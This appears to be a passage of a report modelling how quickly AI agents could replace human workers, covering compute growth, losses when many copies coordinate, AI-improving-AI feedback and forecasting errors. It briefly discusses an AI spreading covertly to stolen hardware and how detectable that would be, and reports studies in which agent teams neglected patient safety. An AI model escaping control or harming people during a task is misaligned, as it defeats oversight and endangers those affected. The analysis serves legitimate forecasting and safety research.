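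If the number of people at work stays constant and the number of AI instances grows in line with capacity, AI's share rises from 1% to 99% in about 6.0 years when capacity grows 4.6-fold a year. At 2.5-fold growth, it takes 10.0 years. The table adds Epoch AI's other estimates of capacity growth.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Time from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 6.0 years |
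| Capacity to run a fixed model, May 2026 estimate | 3.4-fold | 7.5 years |
| Total computing capacity, average since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7.7 years |
| Total computing capacity, year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 9.6 years |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 10.0 years |

The last row measures sales, while the other rows measure a stock. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too, even if it is growing faster now. If sales stayed at their current level, the stock would grow by the same amount each year, so its percentage growth would shrink and exponential growth would end.

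The growth rate may also change during the replacement. If agent capacity grows 4.6-fold a year for two more years and 2.5-fold a year after that, the replacement takes 8.7 years. Software that gets more work out of the same chips would shorten all these times. If progress in that software accelerates, a constant growth rate is the wrong model.

Perhaps the boldest assumption is that growth can continue at these rates for so long. If the number of people stays constant, the AI population has to grow 9,801-fold to go from 1% to 99% of the total. AI hardware already draws tens of gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. If it draws only 10 gigawatts today and the power per instance doesn't change, it will need 98 terawatts when AI reaches 99%. The world's power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts on average. Even with all of that electricity, instances would have to become almost 30 times more energy-efficient.

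The required growth is smaller if AI already has more than a 1% share. Li and Bye estimate how many agents the hardware built from 2025 to 2027 could run. They calculate how many chips can be made from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest component, and multiply by the number of agents per chip. If the agents use today's best models and run day and night, they could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less hardware per agent, the figure is 8 billion.

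If agents running the best models worked alongside 100 million American knowledge workers, the agents would supply 58% to 88% of the combined hours. Their share would reach 99% in another 1.7 to 2.8 years if their hours grew 4.6-fold a year, or in 2.9 to 4.7 years if they grew 2.5-fold a year. These estimates compare the whole world's chips with one country's workers and assume that every chip runs agents. If only a fifth of the chips did, the agents' initial share would be 22% to 58%.

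Providers also need customers for their computing capacity. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on the length of the requests. It estimated that demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second and was growing about 10-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for supply. At those rates, demand would catch up with supply in a year and a half even if supply started out five times as large. The demand estimate is rough, partly because nobody knows the size of the model that produces the average token.

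Li and Bye also see the opposite risk. If the revenues of leading AI developers keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But a fifth of the projected hardware could earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. Either customers increase their spending even faster, or prices fall, or some of the hardware stands idle. A modeller who equates capacity with working AIs assumes that all the hardware will be in use.

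These bounds apply to AI as a whole. One developer can grow faster by taking a larger share of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is also rising fourfold a year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But a developer that starts with 10% of the world's capacity and grows fourfold a year, while the total grows 2.6-fold, would own all of it after 5.3 years and could then grow no faster than the total.

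### When compute is free

When a company replaces an old model with a new one on the same hardware, the new model's compute is free (k is zero) because each new instance uses hardware that an old one used before. A modeller can then reasonably ignore the price of hardware. But the total number of AI instances rises only if the new model needs less hardware than the old one, so the switch by itself doesn't increase AI's share relative to people.

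A developer that has just finished training a model has already paid for hardware that can run copies of it. Training takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the training cluster can run a large number of them. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) estimates that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI would be enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

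Karnofsky's estimate describes a total amount of computing, so the number of copies that can run at once depends on how long the training took. A cluster that did the training in a year can run several hundred million copies. Finishing in three months would take a cluster four times as powerful, which could run four times as many.

In the worked case, a data centre with the computing power of the existing New Carlisle site could run about 44 million instances of Kimi K2.6. If its owner switched all of it from training to running the model, those instances would make up 31% of a workforce that combined them with America's 100 million knowledge workers. The switch could take hours, but doubling the number of instances after that would require another $35 billion of hardware. The number also depends on how much input the work involves. With 128,000 tokens of input per request instead of 8,000,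 output falls about 40-fold, and the site can run only about a million instances.

A modeller should treat such a switch as a jump in the starting level, followed by growth at the speed of the hardware supply. A tenfold jump shortens the replacement by 1.5 years if capacity grows 4.6-fold a year, and by 2.5 years if it grows 2.5-fold. A jump can also produce most of the replacement by itself. If 300 million capable copies started beside 100 million workers, AI would make up 75% of the total on the first day, but reaching 99% would take another 2.3 years at 4.6-fold growth, or 3.8 years at 2.5-fold growth. In that case, free compute would be a good assumption only for the first 75%.

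Companies can also make one use of AI grow very fast for a while by shifting capacity from other uses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. In September, OpenAI had reported a median of just over $600 for mid-August. The increase fits Epoch AI's estimate that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month. OpenAI's total computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, so internal use can grow this fast only by taking capacity from something else. After another 12 monthly doublings, the median researcher would be using almost $10 million of AI a day.

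At the price of Claude Opus 4.7, $2,400 buys about 40 million output tokens, enough to keep 13 agents writing at 35 tokens a second for 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, so its cost depends on what else it could do with the hardware. If customers would otherwise buy the capacity, each token a researcher uses displaces a sale, and the list price is a fair measure of the cost. If the machines would otherwise stand idle, the cost is little more than electricity, though it can rise sharply once demand catches up with supply.

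An AI that spread to stolen hardware wouldn't pay for its computing power, so the reinvestment formula wouldn't apply to it. Its growth would depend on how quickly it found machines it could use. A model as large as Kimi K2.6 couldn't run on most machines, since a single copy needs the memory of at least three GB200 chips. Hintze argues that the storage and computing power current large models need would make their covert spread easy to detect, but adds that better hardware and algorithms may change this.

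## How much is lost when many copies have to work together?

A thousand copies of an AI do a thousand times the work of one copy only if they never get in one another's way. That is realistic for a thousand separate conversations with customers. It is unrealistic for one large project, where copies wait for one another, repeat one another's work and spend time exchanging messages. A single number, λ, can describe the combined effect:

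effective output = N^λ,

where N is the number of copies and one copy working alone has an output of 1. At λ = 1 nothing is lost. At λ = 0.5, 10,000 copies do the work of 100.

N copies produce output of N^λ, so output's growth rate is λ times that of the number of copies. For AI to go from 1% to 99% of the work beside a constant human workforce, its output has to rise 9,801-fold. That takes 9,801 times as many copies at λ = 1 and 96 million times as many at λ = 0.5. The table assumes that all the copies work as one team and that their number grows 4.6-fold a year, as the capacity to run agents has recently.

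| λ | Output of 10,000 copies | Time from 1% to 99% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 6.0 years |
| 0.8 | 1,585 | 7.5 years |
| 0.5 | 100 | 12.0 years |
| 0.3 | 16 | 20.1 years |

Growth is even slower if the team has to pay for its own new members. In the worked case with current prices, one instance earns enough for another in 22 days. At λ = 0.5, a team of 100 earns only ten times as much as one instance, so it needs 220 days to pay for another 100. A team of 10,000 needs six years to double.

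Charles Jones used the exponent λ in a 1995 model of economic growth, where a value below 1 meant that researchers duplicate one another's discoveries. Forecasters have since borrowed it to model how AI could speed up AI research. But an estimate for human scientists is weak evidence about copies of one model, which can share files instantly but tend to make the same mistakes. Experiments on teams of AI agents are better evidence, although most measure something other than λ.

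### Why a thousand copies fall short

Some steps cannot start until others have finished. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use for programs that run on many processors, gives the largest possible speed-up for a job of fixed size:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/N],

where p is the fraction of the work that N workers can do at the same time. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* tested the law on AI teams by varying how many subtasks depended on earlier ones. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that highly parallel tasks gained most from extra agents, that strictly sequential ones gained almost nothing, and that the law set a clear upper bound.

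Under Amdahl's law, λ is not a constant. The next table shows a job of which 99% can run in parallel.

| Copies | Speed-up | λ over the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 0.04 |

A modeller who measured λ with ten copies would expect 10,000 copies to do the work of about 7,000, but they would do the work of only 99. Larger teams can partly avoid this limit by taking on larger jobs, if the sequential part of the work grows more slowly than the rest.

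Communication can grow faster than the team, since 10 copies form 45 pairs and 1,000 copies form 499,500. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token use rose with the square of the number of agents in teams built from a single model. On application development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that tokens used per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents, then rose. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most models completed more tasks in total when the group grew from 10 agents to 20, but the efficiency score of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 73.2% because agents struggled to keep up with requests from their peers.

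Checking also adds work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team. Teams whose members worked separately, with nobody comparing their answers, succeeded on 37% of tasks, against 47% for a single agent. Teams with a coordinator, or with members who debated their answers, did about as well as the single agent but took almost four times as many turns of reasoning and response.

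Identical copies also share blind spots. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the answers of N copies is only as good as averaging

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent answers. With a correlation of just 0.1, a thousand copies are worth 9.9 independent ones, and no number of copies is worth more than ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a similar measure, which a developer can estimate from a small pilot. One of its two parameters indicates whether extra agents keep adding independent evidence or run into a ceiling.

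Copies that think alike may also all make the same choice when they should spread out. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose which service to send their requests to, and at most eight requests could succeed. Each agent received a random number, which was either different for each agent or the same for all nine. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, groups wasted less capacity when the numbers differed, even though the overall rate of choosing each service was nearly identical in both cases. So at least some of the loss from identical copies can be avoided easily, by giving each copy a different random number.

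### Measured returns to larger teams

Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. The largest gain was on financial analysis, where a coordinator and its team raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings. The largest loss was on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where making an object takes a few steps in a fixed order. Success fell from 57% to 17% for agents working separately. Teams with a coordinator lost less, but they still split the job needlessly, with one agent looking up a recipe and another checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

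Averaged over all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member of a team of four had about a quarter of that budget. The result shows that dividing a fixed budget among more agents often achieves nothing. It does not show that λ is zero, because in a population model every new copy brings its own hardware.

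*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, comes closer to the evidence required for a population model. The researchers gave teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild existing software from scratch without internet access. With no central coordinator, the agents announced which subtask they were taking, shared findings in a common log, and merged finished work into one code base. On the benchmark's five hardest tasks, the average share of tests that the rebuilt software passed rose as follows:

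| Agents | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% |
| 8 | 20.7% |
| 32 | 26.5% |
| 128 | 28.8% |

Measuring output by the pass rate gives a λ of only 0.08. This is probably too low, because the later tests are probably harder than the earlier ones, so a team that passes 1.5 times as many has done more than 1.5 times the work. It is fairer to compare how long the team and a single agent take to reach the same pass rate. On one of the tasks, the document converter pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests at the half-hour checkpoint, while a single agent needed between two and six hours to pass that many. If the team took the full half-hour, it was between 4 and 12 times as fast, which gives a λ between 0.29 and 0.51.

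That range is a rough estimate from one task. It also covers only the first 30% of the tests, and the returns may be lower for the rest. After six hours, 128 agents had passed 50.9% of pandoc's tests and 1,024 agents had passed 55.1%, so using eight times as many agents added about four percentage points.

The agents did become better organised as their numbers grew. At 128, they picked reviewers with relevant experience and agreed on a standard procedure for merging code. At 1,024, some specialised in integrating other agents' work. Human organisations do the same. This better organisation may be why the largest team still improved a little instead of getting worse. Kim and colleagues had tested at most nine agents and found that one model's teams performed best with seven.

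Other experiments also suggest that returns fall as teams grow. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes a system of AI research agents and models its performance with a formula in which the benefit of more agents grows only logarithmically, which implies that λ keeps falling as agents are added. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), quality was the same with 256 agents as with 64, and about 45% of the 256 chose to do nothing. But the quality score was already 0.96 out of 1 with 64 agents, so the extra agents had little to add.

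### Work that no copy takes on

A team can also fail because each member assumes that a problem belongs to someone else, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* with five Anthropic models. In one task, either a single agent or a team had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one module. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average, which was impossible with the data provided.

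Teams gave much more weight to cost than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, which involved a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

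Srinivasan and colleagues then used another AI model to read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across the models, the share of cases caught was 24 points higher for single agents than for teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points after controlling for those three behaviours. In the recommender task, the same behaviours explained much less of the gap.

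| Change to the sepsis team | Gain in cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 13 points, not statistically significant |
| Written safety specification | 15 points |
| One coder responsible for overall safety | 26 points |
| Specification and responsible coder | 32 points |

Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. The responsible coder helped because it had both a reason to test the whole program and permission to change any part of it.

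These results do not give a value for λ. The two goals conflicted, so a program that missed more patients also saved more money, and the team's total output was not necessarily lower. The damage would appear later, when a customer had to check for harm that a single agent would have caught. At this scale, the remedy requires only one agent with a different job description. The largest team in the study had 12 members, so it is unclear whether one responsible agent could do the same for a team of a thousand.

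In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that serve different people but draw on the same resource. In one of four settings, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent, and all the agents shared a computing budget too small for everyone's jobs. With Opus 5, the agents together achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent serving all the researchers achieved 64%. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%.

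Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6. With GPT-5.6 Sol, that average rose only from 3.3 to 4.0. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole change.

More communication did not always help. In a second setting, agents had to find urgent appointments for patients at a fully booked clinic. Opus 5 teams whose members could message one another succeeded in 70% of cases, compared with 81% for teams that could only use shared notes and the calendar. Explicit instructions, such as never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, helped most. They raised the messaging teams' success rate to 95%, compared with 84% for a single agent without the instructions. In the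 computing-budget setting, adding a team leader improved results at every team size.

Poor coordination in today's AI teams can therefore be reduced, so a modeller who takes λ from a badly organised team may underestimate a well-organised one. But the best remedy differed between settings, and somebody had to find it each time.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive case of parallel work so far is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that it can. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes roughly 10,000 agents that ran at the same time and could message one another. They produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

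The agents used about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. That is about three messages an hour per agent if all 10,000 worked throughout. Ten thousand agents form 50 million pairs, so most pairs cannot have exchanged a direct message. The group avoided the rapid growth in communication that small teams have when every member talks to every other.

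The problem suited parallel work because agents could try many approaches at once and only one had to succeed. Failed attempts used computing time but did no damage. OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups, with some trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down. Checking a solution also took less work than finding one. A second AI model took only 17 hours to translate the solution into the proof-checking language Lean and verify it.

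Much of the sequential work was already done. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years developing a way to build such breakdowns from an infinite series of layers. The remaining step was to make the external force in their constructions smooth enough to meet the terms of the prize. Nearly 100 agents had also taken around 50 hours to solve a related problem about frictionless fluids, and OpenAI passed that result to the larger group.

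People at OpenAI did some of the coordinating. They moved agents from other problems to this one, used a separate AI tool to collect the best ideas from each group, and replaced the model with a better version during the run. The 88 hours therefore do not measure the performance of 10,000 copies that organised themselves.

The run shows that 10,000 agents can work on one problem without the effort collapsing, but not how much faster they were than a smaller group would have been. OpenAI's groups varied in size, and others worked on versions of the same problem, but the company does not report how large they were or how far they got. The table gives the time that smaller groups would have needed under different values of λ.

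| λ | 10,000 agents | 100 agents | One agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 1 year | 100 years |
| 0.5 | 88 hours | 37 days | 1 year |
| 0.25 | 88 hours | 12 days | 37 days |

All three rows fit the published facts equally well. Distinguishing them requires knowing how long a group of 100 agents takes to solve the same problem. The earlier success with 100 agents can't be used for this because it was on a different and probably easier problem.

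The value of λ also determines what the extra agents cost. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. The Navier–Stokes figure fits the estimate of several million dollars that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine. If λ is 1, a group of 100 would have spent the same amount over a year. If λ is 0.5, the group would have spent about $650,000, so OpenAI paid ten times as much to finish ten times sooner. That can be worthwhile in a race to solve a famous problem, but few employers would pay that much more for ordinary work.

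### When the loss can be ignored

When copies work on separate tasks, λ is close to 1. A thousand copies answering a thousand customers have no reason to communicate, and adding another copy doesn't slow the others down. Lo and Zhao's main model assumes independent instances, which is reasonable for this kind of work, but their separate analysis of coordinated instances also leaves out the losses from working together.

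A search can also come close to λ = 1 if its results are easy to check. Suppose each agent has the same small chance of finding a solution in any given hour, whatever the others do. Then N agents find it N times as fast on average. The benefit shrinks if agents repeat one another's attempts, or if every route to the solution involves a long chain of steps. It disappears once someone has found the answer, since a second copy of the same proof adds very little.

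In many industries, copies will need to work in teams, but not all in the same team. If a company adds more teams of a fixed size as its AI population grows, each copy loses a constant fraction of its output. With teams of 100 and λ = 0.5, each team does the work of ten copies working alone, so nine tenths of the potential output is lost. Total output still doubles whenever the number of copies doubles. At 4.6-fold growth a year, AI therefore reaches any given share of the work 1.5 years later than it would without the loss. If all the copies instead joined one growing team, the same λ would add six years to the time AI takes to go from 1% to 99% of the work.

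Owners have good reason to prefer separate teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) divided 100 agents into teams of different sizes and found that an intermediate size worked better than 100 lone agents or a single team of 100. When agents worked alone and only the best result was kept, 20 agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain from about 100. Groups of teams kept improving for longer as more agents were added.

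Forecasters therefore need to know whether the typical team has to grow along with the AI population. Teams in customer service, bookkeeping and most small software projects do not, because a larger AI population can serve more clients. Teams may have to grow if they work on a single research programme, or for a company racing to finish one product. Separate teams also need separate jobs, so if the AI population grows faster than the number of jobs, the additional copies have to join existing teams or stand idle. A loss that had only delayed replacement then starts to slow it down.

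## Which choices make predicted replacement too slow?

Correcting the four contested choices always lengthens the predicted replacement time, so a modeller who corrects nothing else may produce a forecast that is too slow. Biological models usually assume that new traits arise by accident and that a growth advantage stays constant across generations. These assumptions are reasonable for a gene variant in fruit flies but doubtful for AI systems, which developers redesign on purpose and which now help to design their successors. A 99% share may also be too late a threshold if the changes people care about happen earlier.

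### Redesign instead of random mutation

In their companion paper on the speed of adaptation, Lo and Zhao compare three ways a population can adjust when its environment changes. In their model, every individual in each generation chooses one of two actions. The same action succeeds for everyone, and individuals that chose the other leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if its members choose each action as often as that action succeeds.

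In the paper's numerical example, the first action's success rate jumps from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already chooses it 60% of the time, and the rest still choose it 40% of the time. The well-adapted lineage then has an advantage in log growth per generation of

Δ = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081,

which is the selection coefficient, s, in the replacement rule. The three mechanisms differ in what else can change.

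| Mechanism | How the population adapts | Generations to recover 99% of the lost growth |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Behaviour is fixed; the well-adapted lineage has to outgrow the other | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Badly adapted individuals also learn, closing 10% of the gap each generation, and pass this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Before learning, they also try a variant that closes a random part of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |
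| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, but they keep the best of ten variants | 3.9 |

The Darwinian population changes slowly mainly because the well-adapted lineage starts rare. Under the replacement rule, that lineage needs 114 generations to reach half of the population. Learning avoids this wait because the majority can improve without being replaced. If each generation is a six-month product cycle, the Darwinian mechanism takes 72 years and the agent-directed one takes two or three years.

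Lo and Zhao prove that Lamarckian adaptation is faster than Darwinian in the long run if learning closes more than 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, which is 7.8% in this example. Trying variants then adds further speed. This condition is stricter than necessary in practice. If learning closed only 5% of the gap per generation, it would recover 99% of the lost growth in about 45 generations. Selection would overtake it only after about 300 generations, when almost nothing was left to recover.

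How much it helps to try more variants depends on how hard the problem is. The model represents this difficulty by the largest share of the remaining gap that one variant can close. The next table gives the long-run speed of adaptation relative to trying one variant, with learning still at 10%.

| Largest part of the gap one variant can close | Ten variants | Unlimited variants |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2.7 times as fast | No limit |
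| Half | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
| A tenth | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |

On hard problems, then, a developer with thousands of agents adapts barely faster per generation than one with ten. Extra variants can even slow adaptation if agents must test them one after another. If each test takes as long as the learning step and a variant can close up to half the gap, adding a second variant makes adaptation take about 18% longer in calendar time.

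The model assumes that every variant moves in the right direction, which favors redesign. In Harris's model, a new design can be worse than its parent. Lo and Zhao do consider an evaluator that picks variants by the wrong target. If the target in the example were 55% instead of 60%, the redesigned lineage would settle at 55%. The well-adapted lineage would then keep an advantage of only 0.005 per generation, so it would need about 1,800 generations to go from 1% to 99%.

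Faster adaptation can also prevent replacement. In the Lamarckian case, the majority learns so quickly that the well-adapted lineage soon loses its advantage, and that lineage's share rises only from 0.01% to about 0.015%. Redesign speeds up replacement when only one side can do it. If AI systems improve every few months and people's abilities change much more slowly, AI's advantage keeps growing, and a model with a constant advantage will predict replacement too late.

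### AI that improves AI

A modeller can easily include a changing advantage in the replacement rule by calculating the change in log odds as the integral of the advantage over time, instead of multiplying a constant advantage by time. In the running example with six-month cycles, replacement takes 46 years if A's advantage stays at 0.2 a year, but 14 years if it starts at 0.2 and doubles every five years.

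*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, models whether AI can keep raising its own rate of improvement. The model starts with AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. These systems improve their own software, which makes them more productive, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find.

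Let S be the level of AI software, L the research labour that AIs supply, and C the compute for experiments. Leaving out constants, research input is L^α × C^(1−α), and software grows at the rate

growth of S = (research input)^λ ÷ S^β.

The exponent α measures how much labour matters compared with experiments, λ is the returns to parallel work, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The model holds C constant and makes L proportional to S, so growth is proportional to S^(λα − β). Progress accelerates if λα is greater than β, or in other words if

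r = λα ÷ β

is above 1. Davidson and Houlden's estimates of r range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, and they put the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

An r slightly above 1 does not produce an explosion by itself. If λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, then at r = 1.2, software that has improved a thousandfold progresses only 1.4 times as fast as at the start. It progresses 4.5 times as fast at r = 3.6, and 1/22 as fast at r = 0.4. In the median case, much more of the speed comes from the initial jump when AIs take over the research. Davidson and Houlden expect this jump to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Their model also has a ceiling on software efficiency, and r falls as software approaches it.

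Overall, they give a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten years would. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and do not put much faith in the specific numbers.

Fixed compute is the most obvious obstacle to this feedback, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. The model assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments, though with diminishing returns. With α at 0.5, ten times as much labour raises research input 3.2-fold. If labour were a poorer substitute for experiments, progress would reach a maximum speed that more labour could not raise. But developers add hardware every year, so holding compute constant probably makes the forecast too slow.

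Training time also limits how fast AI can improve. A better training method yields a better model only after a developer has trained one, and if that takes three months, there can be at most four rounds a year. Developers can reduce this delay by using some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of improving the model. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their analysis in which developers do this and reached broadly the same conclusion, that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as before and might be ten times as fast, but thirty times would need a fundamentally new approach. They also assume that nobody pauses the research to understand the results or check that they are safe.

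The best evidence that some feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The published estimate comes from an index of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

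*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new technique like that can speed up progress without feedback, and a modeller who mistook it for feedback would expect the acceleration to continue by itself.

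Doubling the pace of overall progress requires researchers' labour to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that software has to improve two to three times as fast, because part of overall progress comes from extra training compute, which has not sped up. If labour and experiments matter equally, as with α = 0.5, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing to maintain that pace. Cotra's rough guess is that the labour speed-up is now about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic's staff informally report.

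METR's estimate should change a replacement forecast by less than a factor of two. In the example where A's advantage doubles every five years, shortening the doubling time to two and a half years only reduces the time to replacement from 14 years to 9.5, because the advantage still has to build up from the same low starting point.

The estimate also covers only tasks with clear answers. METR has since added more open-ended tasks to its tests, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on those that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Much of the work AI would have to take over from people needs this kind of judgement, so AI's advantage there may be growing more slowly than the index suggests.

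### Milestones before 99%

Even a model with the right growth rate can give a misleadingly late date if it defines replacement as a 99% share. In the running example, A reaches 10% after 24 generations, half after 46 and 99% after 92. For estimating when AI will do most of the work, the relevant figure is 46 generations. The same applies to forecasts based on hardware. If capacity to run agents grows 4.6-fold a year, AI goes from 1% to half in three years and takes another three to reach 99%.

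Control over important decisions could pass to AI earlier still. A company might give AI only a small share of its work, but that share could include purchasing, hiring and approving software changes. Suppose the odds that AI makes a given important decision are ten times the odds that it does an average piece of work. AI then makes half of the important decisions when it does only 9% of the work, which happens after 23 generations. With six-month generations, that takes 11.5 years, compared with 46 years for AI to reach 99% of the work.

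The factor of ten is only an illustration, and it could equally be a tenth. Employers may hand over routine work first and keep the important decisions. Control would then pass to AI later than one would expect from the average share, or never. A modeller therefore has to check which decisions AI already makes and how quickly people could take them back. The same check applies to key resources, which their owners may keep however much of the work AI does.

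In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the choice of milestone matters more with learning than with Darwinian evolution. The Darwinian population recovers 90% of the lost growth after 125 generations and 99.9% after 160, so the stricter target takes only 28% longer. With learning, the times are 11 and 33 generations, so the stricter target takes three times as long. The Darwinian population spends most of its time on a slow start whichever target is used, while the learning population improves from the first generation and reaches 90% quickly.

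The time needed to reach an early milestone also depends more on the starting share. The seven-generation delay from halving A's starting numbers adds 8% to the time needed to reach 99%, but 30% to the time needed to reach 9%. A forecaster who chooses an early milestone therefore has to measure today's share much more carefully.

### Which way forecasts have erred

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd's own forecast, higher than most, was that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected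 OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July.

Some specialists made the same mistake. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate of this task length had already reached about 12 hours, up from five for the previous model. The confidence interval was very wide (5 to 66 hours), but Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

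The most aggressive forecasts instead overestimated the pace of progress. AI 2027, the scenario behind the Rogue Replication Timeline, describes a rise to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%. At 75%, a year of the scenario takes 16 months. Todd's own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion by the end of 2026, may also turn out too high.

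This record is a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume AI will soon stop improving. It is much weaker evidence about population models, because none of these results measures the growth of one population relative to another. Many of the forecasts that Todd scored concern mathematics and coding, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. Revenue is closer to adoption, but it can grow because people use AI in their own jobs. $100 billion a year is $1,000 for each of America's 100 million knowledge workers, which is closer to the price of a software subscription than to a salary.

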